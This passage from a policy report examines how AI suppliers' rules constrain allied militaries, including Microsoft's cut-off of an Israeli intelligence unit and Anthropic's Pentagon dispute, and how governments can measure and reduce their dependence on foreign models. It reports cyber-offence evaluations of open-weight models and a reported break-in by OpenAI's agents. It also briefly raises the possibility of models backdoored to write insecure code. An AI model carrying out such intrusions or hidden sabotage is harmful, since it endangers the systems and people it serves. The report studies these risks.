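Microsoft has no separate military clause. Its April 2025 AI code of conduct prohibits all customers from persistently tracking a person using personal data without that person's consent. Read literally, this would forbid ordinary wiretapping, since no intelligence service asks for consent. Microsoft can cut off a customer it considers in breach "at Microsoft's sole discretion", so an allied service learns what the rule means in practice only when the company enforces it. In 2026 Microsoft added that the code covers certain models from other suppliers that customers use on its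 platform, and in November it clarified its terms on responsible use, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026).

The promise Google removed in February 2025 was about what Google itself would do with AI, so removing it gave customers no new rights. But foreign defence ministries can no longer expect Google to refuse weapons work on principle, and critics can no longer cite the promise. Mednick and colleagues quote Google's new commitment to AI that "supports national security".

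### Llama for allied governments

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a foreign army could download them before Meta gave it permission, but it had no licence to use them because Meta's standard terms exclude military use. In late 2024 Meta waived that exclusion for American agencies and for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, extended the waiver to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions, and wrote that the company would consult the US government before adding other countries.

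The waiver lets allies do more than the other companies' exceptions do. They can train Llama further on secret data, run it on classified networks, and install it on devices in the field. Scale AI, an American contractor, has shown what is possible by adapting Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which helps plan military operations and analyse an enemy's weak points, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

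Meta gives up almost all control in return, and Kaplan leaves the countries responsible for lawful and ethical use. This is at least candid, because Meta could not enforce a stricter rule. It could still refuse to license later models, but that would affect only allies that wanted them.

### The Israeli military and Microsoft

The best-documented case of a supplier enforcing its rules against a foreign military concerns Israel. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military's own servers could not handle wartime demand, and it bought more capacity from outside companies. Mednick and colleagues, drawing on internal company data, documents and interviews, report that in March 2024 the military used Microsoft and OpenAI AI services nearly 200 times as much as before the week leading up to the attack. Between then and July 2024, the data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled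 to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes). Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

The figure of 200 is a ratio to an unpublished starting point, so it shows a steep rise but not how much the military used or how many decisions depended on the models. An intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to transcribe, translate and search intercepted communications, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong translations. The military replied that its analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers.

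OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought OpenAI's models through Azure. A developer that approves its direct military customers may therefore not have approved any that buy through a cloud company, and it depends on that company to check them.

Microsoft initially reported, in May 2025, that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

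+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published by the Guardian and its Israeli partners on 6 August, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022, and that the military had used them to plan airstrikes. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Later reports put the calls alone at up to 8,000 terabytes. At uncompressed telephone quality, this would be about 280 million hours of speech, or some 50 hours for each resident of Gaza and the West Bank. No staff could listen to that much, so the recordings would have been of little use without software to transcribe and search them.

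Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The firm examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, but not the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled one unit's subscriptions to specific storage and AI services but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

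The unit had apparently moved the data more than six weeks before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources, quoted by IMI (2025), a German research group that studies militarisation, said the unit took the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and that the military had lost no operational capability. They would probably say so in any case, but the early transfer makes the claim believable.

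The unit therefore kept its archive, and Microsoft lost business. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that defence IT units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, mostly for office software.

In its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews when circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures might have caught the Israeli project earlier, but they would not have stopped the unit from taking its data elsewhere.

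### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft lost some sales when it refused a foreign military, but Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 shows that a supplier's own government can do much more to a supplier that refuses. Anthropic was already a defence supplier, and agencies used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reports that the company refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted Claude for all lawful defence and intelligence purposes and argued that a private company may not dictate how the government conducts national security operations. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* recounts that talks collapsed and that news of OpenAI's deal with the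 department broke hours later.

In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Israel has no such power over Microsoft. The directive against Anthropic's models followed in June, but there is no evidence that the dispute caused it.

OpenAI's agreement contains limits much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions as uses the company will not allow. But the contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, and it bans AI from directing autonomous weapons only where human control is required. Part of the limit therefore depends on rules that the US government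 can rewrite. The same clause in a contract with an allied army would raise the question of whose law applies. If the ally's own law applied, its parliament could widen the permitted uses without asking OpenAI.

Neither company's ban on domestic surveillance protects the citizens of allied countries from American agencies. When an American agency monitors Danes, it is conducting foreign intelligence, which Anthropic says it supports when lawful.

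### Do suppliers' rules restrain allied militaries?

Berger, a researcher at Stanford Law School, argues that technology companies can act as a check on state surveillance when other checks fail. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and an intelligence service under pressure after a failure has a strong incentive to collect more data, but a company that runs the infrastructure can refuse to help. He extends Rozenshtein's idea of "surveillance intermediaries", companies that stand between the state and the data it wants and have commercial and ideological reasons to resist.

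The Israeli case supports part of this. Microsoft stopped one use of its services by a customer it had courted for decades, though no court or government had ordered it to. But it acted only after journalists had investigated. In a shareholder proposal, the peace group IPJC (2026) stresses that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own human rights checks, identified the misuse. The project had run for about three years. According to the Decoder, Microsoft also examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Local employees with security clearances may know things they are not allowed to tell their company.

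Verification is difficult, but a supplier can learn something without opening a customer's files. Microsoft's own records showed the 200-fold rise in AI use and the storage in the Netherlands. A sudden rise of that size in a military account could trigger a review under rules agreed in advance. The rise would not prove surveillance, since translation work might increase for innocent reasons, but it would prompt the supplier to ask the customer about it.

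The ease of switching suppliers is a more serious weakness. The unit apparently moved thousands of terabytes within days, and the Pentagon had a new supplier within hours. For translation and transcription, a military may not need a supplier, because OpenAI published the weights of its Whisper transcription model in 2022. One company's refusal matters much more if its competitors would also refuse, and there is little sign that they would. EFF, an American digital rights group, asked Google and Amazon how they keep their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. Both companies also supply Israel under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 that binds them to unusually strict controls requested by Israel, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

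The Pentagon's objection was about legitimacy. Voters can't remove Microsoft's board as they can a government, and OpenAI concedes in its principles that it is "not elected" and is not the right body to oversee governments. Yet a company that declines to sell a service does not forbid the state to act. That reply holds only while the state has other suppliers. If buyers can switch easily, a refusal has little effect and hardly threatens democracy. If they can't, the refusal does restrain the military, and it matters a great deal that nobody elected the people who made it. So the objection that refusals are ineffective and the objection that they are illegitimate can't both be strong in the same case. In the Israeli case, switching was easy, so the objection about legitimacy has little force.

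Berger himself worries about how companies would decide what to cut off, since a surveillance unit also uses Word and Excel. He expects frequent cut-offs would make security agencies avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. An agency that then ran a model with published weights on its own servers would escape every company's rules.

A better arrangement would give the records of use to someone in the recipient state who has a right to see them. OpenAI proposes something close to this, in which government oversight officials could examine high-risk deployments, with audit logs where necessary. An ally's parliamentary committee or intelligence inspector could read logs that an American company is not allowed to see, and it answers to the ally's voters. This would work in a country whose inspectors are independent and properly staffed. It would help least where the military already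 escapes control at home, which is where Berger's case for company rules is strongest.

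## How to measure dependence and what reduces it

The Israeli unit whose storage Microsoft cut off in 2025 had used Microsoft heavily, but it lost little because it had apparently moved its archive weeks earlier. How much a government uses a supplier is therefore a poor guide to how much it would lose without that supplier.

### Three quantities

Dependence is the loss a recipient would suffer if supply stopped. It follows from three quantities: the value of the service each month, the value of the best substitute at hand, and the number of months the recipient needs to move its work to a service as good as the old one. In the simplest case:

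loss = (value of the service − value of the substitute) × months needed to switch

Suppose a ministry gets 10 units of value a month from a foreign model, where a unit might be a thousand hours of staff time. If the supplier cuts off access, a weaker model that the ministry already has gives 7 units a month. The ministry needs six months to choose, check and connect an equally good replacement, so it loses 3 units a month, or 18 in total. If it had already tested a second service and could switch in one month, it would lose 3. The table adds two other offices, and all its numbers are invented.

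| Office | Value of service | Value of substitute | Months to switch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry without preparation | 10 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Ministry with a tested fallback | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Translation office, many good models available | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network defence team using a restricted model | 10 | 2 | 6 | 48 |

The formula assumes the substitute works from the first day. If the unprepared ministry needed two months to set up its weaker model, it would lose 20 units in that time and 12 over the next four months, for a total of 32. The formula also assumes an equal replacement exists. Where none does, the loss continues until the supplier returns or a competitor catches up.

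### Use, concentration and sovereignty

The translation office may send a thousand times as many requests as the network defence team, but it would lose about a hundredth as much if it lost access. Suppliers publish usage figures because use is easy to count. NATO's 300 billion tokens a month don't measure what the alliance would lose without OpenAI, because that depends on how well another model would do the same work.

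Dependence is specific to a recipient and a task, so market concentration is an unreliable measure of it. A ministry that buys a product from its only supplier would lose little without it if the ministry's old software did the job nearly as well. A market with five American developers can still leave a recipient dependent, because a single order from Washington could cover all of them.

Sovereignty is the authority and practical ability to decide how a system works and who may use it. A ministry that runs its own model on its own servers has a lot of sovereignty over it, but still depends heavily on a local contractor if nobody else understands the installation. A city that uses a foreign chatbot to draft event notices has no sovereignty over the chatbot but hardly depends on it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask which capability a state controls, at which layer and at what cost, rather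 than treating sovereignty as a single condition.

### What the available counts leave out

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the largest public count of government efforts to become less reliant on others for AI. By June 2026 it had found 184 projects in 67 countries. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of all infrastructure and model projects therefore have a disclosed American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

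The list leaves out most of the arrangements that matter for dependence on model access. It excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI, even if the supplier has adapted it to the government's needs (CNAS, *Sovereign AI Index*, 2026), so Estonia's ChatGPT accounts and Malta's subscriptions would not be counted. This is sensible for a list of attempts to build AI at home, but a country could buy all its AI ready-made from one American company and not appear on it.

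The count of foreign partners is also probably too low. CNAS includes any company whose technology a project critically needs, but only if the company's role has been disclosed. For a planned health supercomputer in Galicia, CNAS lists only Spanish and EU partners because the type of chip is not public, although almost any such machine bought today would contain American-designed chips.

CNAS does not estimate what a project would lose if its foreign partner left, or how soon. It counts an American cloud company and an American chip supplier each as one American partner, even though the cloud company can close an account immediately, while chips already installed would keep working. Not all the projects aim at independence. An article in Lawfare lists six aims behind them, one of which is to rely less on a single provider.

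The other figure commentators often cite is that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI. This is good evidence about who can train frontier models but weak evidence about who can keep a public service going, because running a model for one government takes few chips. About 120 chips could probably handle NATO's cyber defence workload, and a country with a negligible share of the world's computing power can own that many.

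*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, comes closer to measuring dependence. It assesses 12 countries and blocs separately on autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to sustain those capabilities through a shock), across six parts of the supply chain, from energy and minerals to models. Resilience is related to the size of the loss. But a country has no single level of dependence, since its translators and its network defenders may be dependent to very different degrees.

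A ministry can measure its dependence by switching the service off for a week and running the office on the substitute. It would record how much less work staff completed, how long the change took and which programs broke. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests of this kind for security-critical work.

### A planner's model

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, take a more theoretical approach and ask how a government should divide its money. Both work at the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They define sovereignty, S, as a function of four things:

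S = f(D, C, M, N)

D is control over data, including training data and the data that passes through models. C is compute infrastructure, meaning chips, servers and a national cloud. M is model autonomy, or control over the models themselves. N is normative alignment, or how well the systems reflect local languages, values and priorities. Each has a score between 0 and 1, and S is their weighted average, using weights the government chooses.

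Spending raises each score, but by less and less. For data, the score is 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how effectively the country uses it. If ax is 1, the score is 0.63, and doubling the budget raises it to 0.86. Model autonomy follows the same curve, plus a bonus of θ × D × C because data and chips are more useful together. The government should therefore divide its spending among all four so that the next unit of money would raise S by the same amount in each.

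The model also includes openness, O, which runs from 0 for a closed country to 1 for a fully connected one. Openness brings benefits of g × ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly, and exposure to foreign decisions, which costs p × O. With α as the weight on sovereignty and λ as sensitivity to risk, the best level is:

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, p = 0.8 and λ = 1, the best level of openness is 0.375. If a shock such as the June directive made the government 50% more sensitive to risk, raising λ to 1.5, the best level would fall to about 0.17. In most cases the best level is between isolation and full openness, which the paper calls managed interdependence.

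For India, they recommend matching spending on Indian-language data with booked chip time, aiming to keep public chips busy more than 75 per cent of the time, and writing exit terms into contracts with foreign suppliers. They think India should adapt models for health, farming and welfare instead of trying to build a frontier model. Because money is less scarce in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, they worry more that rules and oversight there will lag behind the hardware.

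One feature of the model contradicts the paper's reasoning. According to the paper, a country whose data or computing lags will find model control hard to achieve. But the formula adds the bonus to M instead of making it a condition, so a country with no chips could bring M close to 1 by spending enough on models. Multiplying all of M by C would fix this.

The model's more serious gap as a measure of dependence is that it leaves out time. It assigns the same exposure to a country that could replace a supplier in a week as to one that would need a year. It can also assign the same openness to a country with three suppliers as to a country with one. The paper suggests that officials, academics and civil society score the weights, which would make the government's priorities explicit but would not show how much harm a cut-off would do.

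### Which layers a state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate the cost of different forms of sovereignty. The first three columns below follow their account, and the last adds what would usually still come from abroad.

| Layer | What the state controls | Rough cost | What usually stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Machines that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, parts, often the original model |
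| Data and governance | The data that systems use, and the legal power to audit them | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | The model or service |
| National models | Published models adapted to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | The original model and its successors |
| Evaluation and staff | Tests of what models can do, and people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to unreleased models |
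| Frontier training | Its own model among the world's strongest | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Chips and chipmaking equipment |

They conclude that the last row is out of reach for nearly every state. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Better methods alone halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as capable as last year's best, but by then the newest models will be more capable.

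Under the formula, the inference layer reduces dependence the most because it gives a ministry a substitute that a foreign supplier can't switch off. Evaluation and staff shorten the time needed to switch models, much of which is spent checking that the new one works. Control over data protects citizens' privacy but barely reduces the loss from a cut-off.

### Several suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries (in practice, the United States and China), with an open-weight model as a further fallback. Few allied governments would send official files to a Chinese company's servers, so their realistic options are an American supplier and a French one, or two American ones.

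The benefit of a second supplier depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of being unavailable on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, both are unavailable on one day in 10,000. But if a fifth of each supplier's risk comes from US government orders that cover every American developer, both are unavailable on about one day in 500. Using two American suppliers therefore protects an allied government well against a bankruptcy or technical fault, but poorly against such orders.

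Keeping a second supplier ready also costs money. Suppose it costs the ministry in the earlier example 0.2 units a month, or 2.4 a year, and would save 15 units in a cut-off. It would then pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off were above 16 per cent a year. That is a high probability for most offices, but a second supplier is also useful during ordinary outages and price rises. The network defence team has far more at stake, so a much smaller chance would justify the cost.

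The American government seems to agree about its own systems. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the president told the national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### Hosting at home

Hosting a model at home protects supply only if the government also controls the weights and the machines. CNAS lists a sovereign cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips as operational, and names Oracle as its operator. That arrangement can keep government data in the emirate, but Washington could still give Oracle an order.

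CNAS argues that national data centres only shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. This is true, but the layer affects how quickly a government feels the loss of access. A government that loses an American API loses the service within hours. If it owns its machines and the weights, and instead loses access to new American chips, it has several years before its equipment wears out. It would be at a growing disadvantage, but its service would continue and it would have time to look for other chips.

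### Open-weight models as a substitute

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists developers' inability to take back published weights as both a benefit and a danger. A ministry needs to know how much worse an open-weight model is than the one it would lose if access were withdrawn.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ by task. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in its latest cybersecurity estimate, dated 16 October, and at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with furniture assembly. AISI's estimate, published in July, was four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The methods differ, so the October figure does not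 show that the gap has widened again.

For office work, a lag of this size means using a model roughly as capable as the best closed models were in the spring. A permit office would notice little difference, and its substitute might be worth 9 or more out of 10 in the formula. The substitute could also be cheaper. In AISI's simulated network attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

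Cyber defence is harder. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is a useful case because American and British government evaluators examined it together. One of their two tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The other was "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network.

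| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws that let the model run its own code on the target | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given here | 1 | 6 and 7 |

These results, from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), show that Kimi K3 was a poor replacement for the strongest closed models in July. Each model had only ten attempts, but the difference in average steps supports the same conclusion. The tests covered only cybersecurity tasks.

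The comparison favours the closed models in one respect. The evaluators switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an allied agency without vetted access gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 1.5 per cent of demanding cyber requests in the company's own test. For such an agency, Kimi K3 may already have been the more useful tool, though nobody seems to have tested the two under those conditions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July.

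Open models have also improved since. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The task differs from ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 did build complete attacks, which Kimi K3 had failed to do.

A ministry also needs hardware to run a model itself. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the evaluation, TechInformed reports, so others can now run it on their own machines. The company recommends at least 64 accelerator chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A small installation would pay more per chip, and 64 chips would serve only a limited number of users, but a national government could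 easily afford them. Buying the machines after a cut-off would take months, so the model counts as a fallback only if they are already running.

### The objection about Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models of 2026, including Kimi K3 and the GLM series, come from China. Critics object that a government that falls back on them would depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

The objection is strong against a Chinese company's hosted service, which Beijing could order the company to close or monitor, but much weaker against a downloaded copy. If China banned further releases, the ministry would keep the model it had and fall behind gradually. If its monthly disadvantage grew by 0.25 units each month, it would lose 5.25 units over the six months it needed to find a replacement, compared with 18 in the original example. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that future Chinese models may stay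 private, and treat this as a reason to store copies now.

A copy can still cause harm even if no one withdraws it. Its developer may have trained it to avoid some political subjects or, less likely, to write insecure code in certain circumstances. Testing can find the first problem fairly easily but may miss the second. A ministry can reasonably use such a model to sort letters but not to write software for the tax authority.

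The United States could also take away both a ministry's main service and its fallback if it restricted Chinese open-weight models and pressed its allies to do the same. In July 2026, reports that it might restrict these models prompted a letter on behalf of 179 technology founders and companies and, two days later, a joint statement from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in favour of open models. The founders' letter proposed stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates remotely than for public weights running on domestic machines, a distinction that would avoid much of this problem.

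Governments have mostly built on American models so far. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose what they build on, CNAS found that 14 use Meta's Llama. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE use Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped to build Kazakhstan's national model. Singapore, the UAE and Kazakhstan also have agreements with OpenAI. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was not hedging, but a project based on Qwen is at least a small hedge, even if its sponsors did not intend one.

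### Domestic and European suppliers

A domestic model removes the foreign developer from the chain but is lower in quality. CNAS reports that about 40 per cent of the national models it tracks are now trained from scratch, partly because countries fear losing foreign suppliers. These all lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

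Such a model can be good enough for a narrow task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. This shows that a canton can handle a well-defined task without a frontier model. It doesn't show that Apertus is stronger in general, because an American model adapted with the same care might have closed the gap.

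In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. That is no more than 2.7 million chip-hours, about what DeepSeek reported for the final run of its V3 model. The group published the weights, so other governments can use them too. The US government can't recall the finished model, even though it was trained on American chips.

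Mistral gives European governments a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and several national projects build on its published models. CNAS judges that neither Mistral nor any other alternative matches what the United States offers across all the layers. A ministry can use Mistral without that full match, as long as the model can do the ministry's particular job. Measuring Europe's dependence therefore requires testing Mistral's models on each job.

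### Shared regional capacity

Small states can pool their money. The EU plans four or five large computing sites, called gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each. The programme behind them, InvestAI, aims to mobilise €200 billion. One site could run an open model for every EU government with capacity to spare, and could also train a respectable model. Europe would still import the chips and would pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity.

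Pooling works less well as insurance than it first appears to, because an American order would cut off every member state at once and all of them would turn to the shared machines in the same week. Members can share the cost of testing, staff and stored weights, but together they need nearly as many chips as they would separately. Chips that normally serve researchers could meet the extra demand if members had agreed beforehand whose work would stop and which ministries would get access first.

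### Guaranteed access and the example of GPS

A government could also ask Washington for standing assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski propose assurances like those states negotiate for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for breach.

The most useful clause may be one that requires advance notice. If the ministry in the first example had three months' warning, it could finish half of its six-month move before the service stopped, and its loss would fall from 18 to 9. Washington would find notice hard to grant in the cases that worry it most, because it won't leave a model running for three months if it believes the model is dangerous. Notice is more realistic for retirements, price changes and disputes that don't involve an urgent threat.

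The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies do not fully trust such assurances. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe later built its own system, Galileo, although most of the states paying for it were American allies. Russia revived its GLONASS system, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make both allies and rivals build their own systems.

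Fear of denial explains only part of Europe's decision to build Galileo, because European governments also wanted contracts for their space industry and a more accurate civilian signal. The EU approved the project in 2002, and the first services began in December 2016. A government that starts building a substitute after a scare about losing access can expect to remain dependent for a long time.

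Galileo's users gained more from using it alongside GPS than they would have from replacing GPS with it. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to make the two systems' civilian signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use both together. If one system fails, the phone keeps working on the other without any action by its owner, so the switching time is close to zero. A ministry can copy this cheaply by building software that can call any of several models.

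A European frontier developer would be much harder to sustain than Galileo. A navigation satellite stays useful for more than a decade, but a frontier model falls behind within months, and its successor costs several times as much. Given the Galileo precedent, allies are likely to pay for substitutes, but they are therefore less likely to pay for one as capable as the model it replaces.

### What governments have done since June 2026

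Allied leaders promised in June to rely less on American models, but it is unclear whether any government has changed supplier because of the directive. CNAS's data, which end that month, show 41 new national projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, and a growing share with no disclosed foreign partner. Governments must have planned most of these before 12 June, so the directive did not start this trend, though it may have strengthened it.

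Most known decisions from later in the year point towards more American supply. By late November ENISA and France's cybersecurity agency were working with American developers, Chile had signed with OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi had extended its work with the company. These governments may still worry about dependence. An agency can sensibly use the best model available while its government pays for a fallback, and a new fallback takes more than five months to build.

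Britain is doing both. It is campaigning to regain early access to American models, and it also has a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI firms, which began two months before the directive, and a plan for a £750 million national supercomputer by 2030. British companies are training an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, with release due in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British ministries could use the new model as a fallback, but Britain's AI Security Institute would still need American developers to give it access to their models.

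## Who holds leverage over whom

Britain would lose a good deal if American developers stopped showing it their unreleased models. But whether anyone could use that reliance to change British policy also depends on what the other side would lose from a break, and on whether British ministers believe it would go through with one.

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decisions because it would lose more from a break than you would. For two parties A and B:

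leverage of A over B = B's loss from a break − A's loss from a break

Party A's leverage over party B is what B would lose if the relationship ended, minus what A would lose. If the result is negative, B has the advantage. Dependence is B's loss alone, so two parties can depend heavily on each other while neither has leverage. If OpenAI shows a ministry that its model drafts letters well and the ministry buys it, OpenAI has changed a decision by persuasion, without being able to threaten anything. A supplier has market power if it can charge well above its costs because buyers have few alternatives. It may use that power only to make money, without changing the ministry's policies.

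### What each side stands to lose

The unprepared ministry in the earlier example would lose 18 units if its foreign model disappeared. Suppose that this figure already subtracts the fees the ministry would save, and that the supplier would lose 6 of the same units in fees. The supplier then has an advantage of 12 units.

But if other customers are watching and some leave out of fear, the supplier loses another 18. Its total loss rises to 24, which gives the ministry the advantage, although nothing about the ministry has changed. The numbers in the table are invented.

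| Situation | Ministry's loss | Other side's loss | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared ministry, no other customer reacts | 18 | 6 | Supplier, by 12 |
| Unprepared ministry, other customers leave | 18 | 24 | Ministry, by 6 |
| Ministry with a tested fallback, no other customer reacts | 3 | 6 | Ministry, by 3 |
| Home government orders the cut-off, other customers leave | 18 | 2 for the government, 24 for the supplier | Government, by 16 |

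In the last row, the government that gives the order loses 2, which represents some diplomatic friction and lost tax, while the company bears the remaining losses, including the fees. Woodward and Rogoyski note that withdrawal is commercially unattractive because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but that the June directive overrode this interest.

A threat also has to be believable. If the ministry thinks there is a one in four chance the supplier will carry out its threat, its expected loss from refusing is 4.5, so it would accept a demand that made it lose 4 and refuse one that made it lose 5. Once the ministry has refused, the supplier has little reason to carry out the threat, because it would lose 6 and still not get what it wanted. It might do so to convince the next customer that it is serious, but this would also frighten customers away.

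### Three theories and their critics

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote about this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which other economists ignored at the time. Its central idea, according to Eichengreen in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, is the "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself. One of Hirschman's cases was Nazi Germany, which paid eastern European countries more than the world price for their exports. According to Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Hirschman thought that such subsidies were unnecessary and that ordinary trade between a large country and a small one could create the same power unintentionally.

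Hirschman later criticised his own book for neglecting how much each side cares. A small country may want to escape more than a large one wants to dominate it, and may accept losses that its partner would not.

Liu and Yang (2025) test his theory with trade data in *International Power*. They measure power by how unequally two countries depend on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). This measure may understate American power over AI, because customs data include chip shipments but not a ministry's subscription to a model.

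In *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter of a book first published in 1977, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) define power as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, at an acceptable cost. They argue that when countries depend on each other, unequal dependence is the most likely source of influence, and that the less dependent side may be able to use it on unrelated issues too. The value of the trade matters less than how the goods are used. A country that imports all its oil depends on the supply far more than one that imports furs and jewellery worth the same amount. The translation office and the network defence team in the previous section differ in the same way.

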